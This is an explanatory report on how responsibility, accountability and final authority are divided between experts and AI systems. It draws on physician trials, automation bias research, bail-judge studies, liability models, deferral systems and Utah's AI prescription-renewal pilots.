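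In war, it is more likely that no one is held responsible. US law bars most claims against the government for combat activities and for injuries abroad, so families of the children killed in Minab have almost no way to get compensation through American courts. Palantir has said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and the Pentagon has not publicly held any officer responsible.

No experiment described here measured control and blame together. A good test would describe the same injury to several groups of mock jurors, vary how much time and information the doctor had, and ask each group to divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. If the doctor's share stayed the same as the doctor's control shrank, the result would support Elish's claim about juries.

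## Does assigning responsibility make experts more careful?

Telling experts that they are responsible for a decision does not seem to make them more careful on its own. In a 2026 trial, physicians who read that they alone were responsible for the diagnosis did no better than those who read nothing about responsibility. A reminder of responsibility that appeared when physicians disagreed with the AI raised accuracy considerably, but it also included an instruction to check again, which may be what helped. In older experiments, students made fewer errors with automation when they had to answer for their accuracy. Responsibility can also backfire, because people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The best evidence of this comes from bail judges.

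### Four ways to divide responsibility

When people share a task, each may feel less responsible for it, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, explains that this also happens when people share a task with an automated system. A doctor may check a case less because the AI has already analyzed it, just as a lawyer may assume that a colleague has read the sources.

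Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether stating who is responsible affects diagnostic quality in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 24 in each. The physicians worked through five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their own.

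The trial's protocol describes what each group saw:

| Arrangement | What the physicians saw | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | The physician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI is involved | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | The physician and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
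| Dynamic | The AI's confidence level and, when the two disagreed, a prompt to verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group was 9.6 points less accurate than the control group, which could be due to chance, but its members' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well.

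Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness. The dynamic group's gap of 0.040 is too small to be an average of the gaps in individual cases, because physicians would have needed near-certainty in every right answer and almost no confidence in every wrong one. It is probably the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. If so, the equal group was about 88% confident and right half the time, while the dynamic group was about 76% confident and right 72% of the time.

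Assigning physicians full responsibility may have changed little because they already assumed they had it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician said that if a psychiatrist trusts the machine and a patient dies by suicide, it is still the psychiatrist's fault. The trial was also small, and its confidence interval for full responsibility ran from about 9 points worse to 10 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

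### Did responsibility do the work?

The dynamic group saw the AI's confidence level, an instruction to verify and a statement about responsibility, any of which could have raised accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that a prompt at the moment of conflict works better than a statement before the task. But they also report that the other responsibility groups saw a reminder of their arrangement during each case, so the difference was not simply one of timing. A better test would give another group the same confidence level and instruction to verify, without mentioning responsibility.

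It is also unclear whether the dynamic group became better at catching wrong advice. Its physicians changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control and full groups. If GPT-5.2 was usually right when they disagreed with it, the gain could have come from accepting more right advice. Liu and Wu do not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the trial gives no RAIR or RSR.

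The equal group changed its diagnoses about as often as the dynamic group but finished 22 points less accurate. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this if sharing responsibility made physicians less choosy about when to switch. But Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and with 24 physicians in each group, chance may account for part of the difference.

Physicians also had little opportunity to verify anything. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's registry entry, lists the whole session as about 10 minutes, which is less than a minute per case even before subtracting time for the final questionnaire. Having "sole responsibility" also had no consequences, because nobody could sue or discipline the physicians.

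The analyst did not know which group was which, but the physicians knew what they had read about responsibility. They may also have guessed from a prompt to verify what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers registered the trial in June 2026, almost five months after it ended. Their paper says they had recorded their plan on another site before collecting data, but the protocol says only that they did so before the formal analysis. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

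### What people have to answer for

*Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. The physicians in Liu and Wu's study read about responsibility but never had to justify a diagnosis to anyone. Older experiments on automation come closer to testing accountability.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the 1990s, describes the problem those experiments tried to solve. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When it gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, students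 followed an average of 3.92. They did this even though they thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Holding students accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. A hospital that judges its doctors mainly by how many patients they see may therefore not make them more careful.

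Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, report in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often, and the earlier *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) describes the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so this pattern doesn't show that an employer can make people feel accountable by announcing a rule.

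Accountability may matter more when the automation is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, unless they were held accountable for their performance.

Organisations can hold people accountable for their results or for how they reached them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* followed more than 1,000 forecasters for ten months. Those accountable for results became more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reported three laboratory studies in which people accountable for their reasoning did better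 on simple judgments but had no such advantage on complex ones. Unlike forecasters, radiologists often don't learn whether they were right, so holding them accountable for results may be practical only on sets of old cases with known outcomes.

No one seems to have closely replicated the 2000 experiment with experts and a current LLM. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is an experiment in which people forecast product demand with an AI tool. It varies both trust in the tool and accountability for its errors, but it runs until December 2027.

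### When fear of blame changes the decision

A defensive decision is one that protects the person making it, even if another choice would be better for the person it affects. Following AI advice can be defensive because the expert can cite the advice to justify the decision if things go wrong.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found signs of this among bail judges. Judges in Kentucky already saw an algorithm's risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began receiving recommendations for defendants who scored below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). The recommendations added no new prediction about the defendant, but a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

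Albright argues that the recommendations made mistakes less risky for judges, who could say they had followed official advice. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because judges may also have read a recommendation as state policy. It is also unclear whether following the advice was bad. Judges tend to get more blame for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. The recommendations may have partly corrected an existing habit of jailing people to avoid blame.

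In a more worrying example, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote. The extra scrutiny apparently put more people in jail, with little change in misconduct by defendants awaiting trial.

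The evidence that fear of blame makes doctors follow AI is much weaker. Physicians in the psychiatry interviews worried about legal risk if they departed from an AI's recommendations, and the mock-jury experiments suggest the worry is reasonable. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), physicians feared that they and their colleagues would default to an AI's decision in a busy hospital, and they expected their defensive practices to change. These are physicians' predictions rather than observations of their behavior.

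Fear of blame could also affect when doctors ask for advice. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model in which physicians overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. They avoid it when they are most uncertain, because they could be held liable if they asked for advice and then didn't follow it. If real doctors behave this way, they will tend to go without AI advice on the cases where they most need help.

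None of these studies measured whether AI leads doctors to order needless tests, but there is some evidence on how the threat of lawsuits affects spending in general. In 2019 the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the US military health system who could sue over negligent care with active-duty patients who could not. They found suggestive evidence that removing the threat of a lawsuit cut hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. An AI system that raises many false alarms might add to such spending, since a lawyer could later ask about each one.

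Pressure can also make people rely less on good advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that people who expect to be held accountable scrutinise advice more closely, and so pay more attention to an algorithm's imperfections. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that concern about what a recent acquaintance would think could distort people's decisions, even when it made them less successful at the task.

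### What a workable assignment names

In several failures, including the fake citations in Mississippi and reportedly the Minab strike, nobody had clearly taken on the job of checking. A rule that "humans remain responsible" would not have specified what the lawyers or the military staff should check.

Assigning responsibility also would not have given the experts time. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models physicians who choose between diagnosing with AI and diagnosing independently. In the model, physicians switch to independent diagnosis once their share of the liability passes a threshold. That threshold is lower when errors cost more and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort.

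A simplified example with invented numbers shows why staffing matters. Suppose an independent diagnosis takes $20 worth of a physician's time and lowers the chance of a $10,000 error by one percentage point. It prevents $100 in losses on average, so a physician who cares only about money will do it if they bear more than 20% of the loss. If a full waiting room raises the value of their time to $80, the threshold rises to 80%. At $120, even full liability isn't enough. Physicians also care about their patients, but they still can't make an independent diagnosis without enough time.

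*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight. The overseer has to know that they may override the system, have practised on cases where it was wrong, and see its confidence and limits at the moment of decision. Overriding it must not hurt their career, for example by lowering their throughput figures. For a hospital ward that uses AI to draft discharge letters, an assignment that meets most of these conditions might look like this:

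| Question | Vague assignment | Workable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Clinical staff | The doctor discharging the patient, or a named substitute |
| What do they check? | The draft | Every drug, dose and diagnosis, and whether anything important is missing |
| How much time do they have? | Not stated | Four minutes per letter, set aside in the schedule |
| What can they see? | The draft | The draft beside the patient's chart, with the source of each statement |
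| What can they do? | Use their judgment | Reject the draft and write their own, without a penalty for taking longer |
| What does the hospital log? | A signature | The draft, the software version, the records the doctor opened and the changes they made |

If the ward sends 30 letters a day, the checks take two hours. A manager who can provide only one hour should reduce the number of AI drafts or limit the check to the most dangerous items. Otherwise the doctor has to decide which letters to leave unchecked, and will probably get the blame if one of them is wrong.

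If doctors have to log a written reason only when they reject the AI's advice, they may have an incentive to accept it, because accepting is quicker and leaves less for a lawyer to question. The hospital could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of decisions, whether the doctor accepted the advice or not.

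## Should the expert keep the final say?

The expert should not always keep the final say. When an AI system is clearly better than the expert at a task, letting the expert overrule it usually lowers accuracy, because experts reject right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Their final say can still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more severe than the ones they introduce, or if they have information the AI lacks. A promising alternative is to let the AI decide the cases it handles best and pass the rest to an expert. Utah is working towards this with prescription renewals, but its published results come from a phase in which a physician had to approve every renewal.

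### When overruling the AI helps

The AI alone is right in two groups of cases: those where both are right and those where only the AI is. By the earlier formula for final accuracy, an expert with AI keeps the first group, loses a share of the second (1 − RAIR), and gains a share of the cases that only the expert got right (RSR). The expert therefore improves on the AI only if:

share only expert right × RSR > share only AI right × (1 − RAIR)

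The left side is the share of cases in which the expert corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the expert rejects its correct answer.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the expert alone was right in 6% and the AI alone in 16%. With an RSR of 65%, the expert corrected the AI in 3.9% of cases. To be more accurate than the AI, the expert had to reject its right answers in fewer than 3.9% of cases, which required a RAIR above about 76%. The expert's RAIR was only 65%, so their final accuracy was 1.7 points below the AI's.

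Better AI makes the condition harder to meet. If only the expert is right in 2% of cases and only the AI is right in 20%, an expert with the same RSR needs a RAIR above 93%.

The physicians who used CORA did not meet the condition. CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians with CORA were right in 608 (82.6%). They corrected 31 of its errors but rejected 61 of its right answers. They also abandoned six right answers on which they and CORA had originally agreed.

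### The argument for letting AI decide alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having a doctor supervise it will make care worse.

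Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports two reasons why giving doctors the final say might make decisions worse. People tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Doctors may also lose skill as they rely on AI. The first reason is compatible with the evidence on automation bias, because the same people can reject correct advice and accept wrong advice, as the physicians who used CORA did.

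The essay's main comparisons, as Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report them, favour the AI by wide margins:

| AI system and test | AI alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE: appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| OpenAI's o3: right diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% on 302 of the cases |
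| Microsoft's diagnostic system: right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases | About four times the physicians' rate | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
| A voice assistant: median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The diagnostic gaps probably overstate the AI's advantage. A doctor facing a rare disease would normally look things up and call a specialist, which the doctors in Microsoft's comparison were not allowed to do. The insulin result is more convincing because it comes from a randomised trial with real patients. But adjusting the dose of one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient.

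AI has also managed whole cases in simulations. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested an LLM on four acute cases that required it to interpret text, audio and images, and compared it with an expert emergency physician and more than 14,000 attempts by medical students. The LLM stabilised patients and solved complex cases. Four cases are too few to show how often it would make a rare but fatal mistake.

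Most of these systems are now out of date, which if anything strengthens the essay's case, because an old model's success at a task suggests that newer models can do it too. Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. They also rely on results from older models, but this is less inconsistent than it seems, because an old model's failure is only weak evidence that newer ones would fail.

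Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

The argument's larger gap is that it mostly compares AI alone with doctors who can overrule the AI whenever they like. If that kind of supervision lowers accuracy, a hospital could remove the doctor, or instead have the doctor decide only some cases.

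### Are the tests too clean?

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' reluctance matters, but it doesn't show which kind of care is safer.

A better objection is that nearly all the comparisons use written or simulated cases. In a written case, someone has already decided which facts matter. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. epocrates calls the exchange of information between AI and user a known point of failure.

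Higher scores on such tests may not lead to better health either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which an LLM improved clinicians' notes but had no clear effect on treatment failures. That trial can't show how AI would do alone, though, because clinicians made the decisions and fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that reviewers audited. Ranji's objection is a good reason to test AI on real patients before giving it authority, but it isn't evidence that doctors would do better than AI.

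### What does the expert know that the AI doesn't?

An expert who has information the AI lacks will be right more often when the AI is wrong, so the expert's overrides are more likely to help. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, had the caller's account as well as the risk score.

In a Utah pilot, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions using pharmacy dispensing records and what patients tell it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a full health record could also show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that a hospital has stopped the drug, or that the patient has become pregnant. The memo acknowledges that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the purpose of the pilot.

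But a doctor's approval adds information only if the doctor looks for it. The memo also points out that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. A doctor who sees only the AI's summary adds a second judgment but no new facts. Giving the AI the full record might help more than the doctor's approval does.

### Severe errors, values and accountability

An expert who lowers accuracy can still reduce harm. In the 1,000 cases, the expert corrected 39 of the AI's errors and rejected 56 of its right answers. If the corrected errors would have done, on average, more than about 1.4 times (56 ÷ 39) as much harm as the wrong rejections, the expert should keep the final say despite the lower accuracy. The AI should have it if the ratio is lower, which is possible because the right answers that experts reject may include the diagnosis of a deadly disease, so a hospital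 has to measure the severity of both kinds of error.

AI errors can also affect many patients at once. Different doctors make different mistakes, but a faulty software update could cause thousands of patients to receive the same wrong dose before anyone notices. This is a reason to monitor the system closely and have a quick way to switch it off, even when its average record is excellent.

Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and milder side effects. This supports giving the final say to the patient rather than the doctor, who can misjudge the patient's wishes just as an AI can. Values are a stronger reason for human control in war. An analyst who weighs expected civilian deaths against a military gain is making a moral judgment, and the people at risk have no say. No set of past cases can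 prove that an AI makes that judgment correctly.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result, but it need not be the person who made the decision. In the Utah pilots, every prescription goes out under the licence of an overseeing physician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But a physician who never sees the renewal is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. It would be fairer for the company to bear most of the cost of any harm.

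Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo called for removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves or buy malpractice cover.

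### How a deferral system divides the cases

A deferral system lets the AI decide some cases and passes the others to an expert. An influential early example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators published in 2023. It learned when to defer by using the AI's confidence score, the clinician's answer and the true result. In a simulation based on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than standard double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by about two-thirds.

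To build such a system, a hospital starts with old cases whose outcomes it knows. For each one, it records the AI's answer and confidence, and the answer of an expert who worked alone. It then sorts the cases by confidence and compares the two. The invented 1,000 cases might divide like this:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Expert right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 686 (98%) | 588 (84%) | AI |
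| Medium | 200 | 164 (82%) | 140 (70%) | AI |
| Low | 100 | 50 (50%) | 72 (72%) | Expert |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) | |

If the expert decides only the 100 low-confidence cases, a tenth of the total, 922 decisions are right. The AI alone got 900 right, and the expert who reviewed everything got 883.

The AI's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to defer to the expert. In the medium row, the AI is wrong on 18% of cases and the expert on 30%, so a hospital that gave these cases to the expert out of caution would make more errors. The choice should depend on which of them does better on that kind of case, preferably with severe errors counted more heavily.

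The hospital should then test the rule on a separate set of cases, since a rule nearly always looks best on the data used to choose it. The expert may also do worse in practice than in the old cases. Someone who sees only hard cases may tire or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

Some newer systems can decline to answer. Bokov and colleagues cite 2026 research in which abstaining from uncertain decisions made AI more reliable on medical text. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a study of virtual urgent care in which the AI's confidence was too low to give recommendations in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints. Withholding advice in those cases may be sensible, but a clinic would still need enough doctors for a fifth of its patients. The Swedish breast screening trial divided the work more conservatively,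 using the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

If an AI refers cases to an expert only when its confidence is low, the expert never sees the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. In the example, the AI is wrong in 14 of the 700 high-confidence cases.

Having an expert review all 700 would be a poor solution. Suppose the expert alone is right in 6 of them and the AI alone is right in 104. With RAIR and RSR both at 65%, the expert would correct about 4 of the AI's errors and reject about 36 of its right answers. The review would be worthwhile only if each corrected error was about nine times as severe as each new one.

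Fixed rules can catch some confident mistakes because they don't depend on the AI's confidence. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must pass a patient to a clinician if the patient asks or shows any sign of suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, mania or pregnancy. These rules still need the right information, so a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will not trigger the pregnancy rule.

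Random audits can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for. They can also show that the error rate is rising, as it might after a hospital buys a new scanner. But they do little for patients outside the sample. If reviewers checked 10% of the 700 cases, they would see only one or two of the 14 errors on average.

### Utah's pilots

In January 2026, Utah announced what it calls the first state-approved programme in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company Doctronic as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

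The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second phase, the system can send renewals directly, and the company checks 10% of them.

Other companies have since joined, with different requirements for moving to lighter review:

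| Company | What the AI may do | Requirement for lighter review |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common drugs | 250 renewals in each group of drugs, and state approval |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | More than 98% agreement with a physician on the first 250 requests |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin | At least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases, and no missed safety rule |

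The Nolla pilot gives AI the most authority because its system can start a treatment, but two physicians must first approve every prescription. The system cannot treat minors, pregnant patients or severe acne.

A sample of 250 renewals is enough to expose a common problem but not a rare one. Even if none of them caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Requiring 250 renewals for each group of drugs is an improvement, because Doctronic originally needed only 250 in total.

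### Early results from Doctronic

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and the first reviewer would want more information about roughly 65 of them.

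A second physician then reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The figure rose to 97% when approval by either physician counted, but a review limited to those cases could only raise it. If second reviewers had also looked at the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those.

Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). The 91% figure for renewals does not disprove that claim, because renewals are a different task, but it shows why a pilot is necessary. If the two rates are counted the same way, 91% is also well below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

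Agreement between the AI and physicians also doesn't guarantee that a renewal is safe. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, relying on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had also given the state analyses of disagreements between its system and the supervising clinicians, and none of the reported cases was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These results are reassuring about the supervised system, but they can't show what would happen without a physician's approval. The office also said it did not yet have robust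 evidence of benefits.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

Some of the medical concerns led to changes. The May memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it asks for recent blood tests before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test on file for the diuretic chlorthalidone. The memo also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and the state has since removed it.

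The state's best argument is that many patients have no careful doctor who could renew their prescriptions instead of the AI. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. If the AI keeps people from running out of a blood pressure drug, it could save lives even if it sometimes renews one that a careful doctor would have stopped. To test this, the state would need to compare similar patients with and without access to the AI, and count strokes and hospital admissions as well as agreement between reviewers.

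Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use quickly leads to much wider ones (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). State officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's experiment by October.
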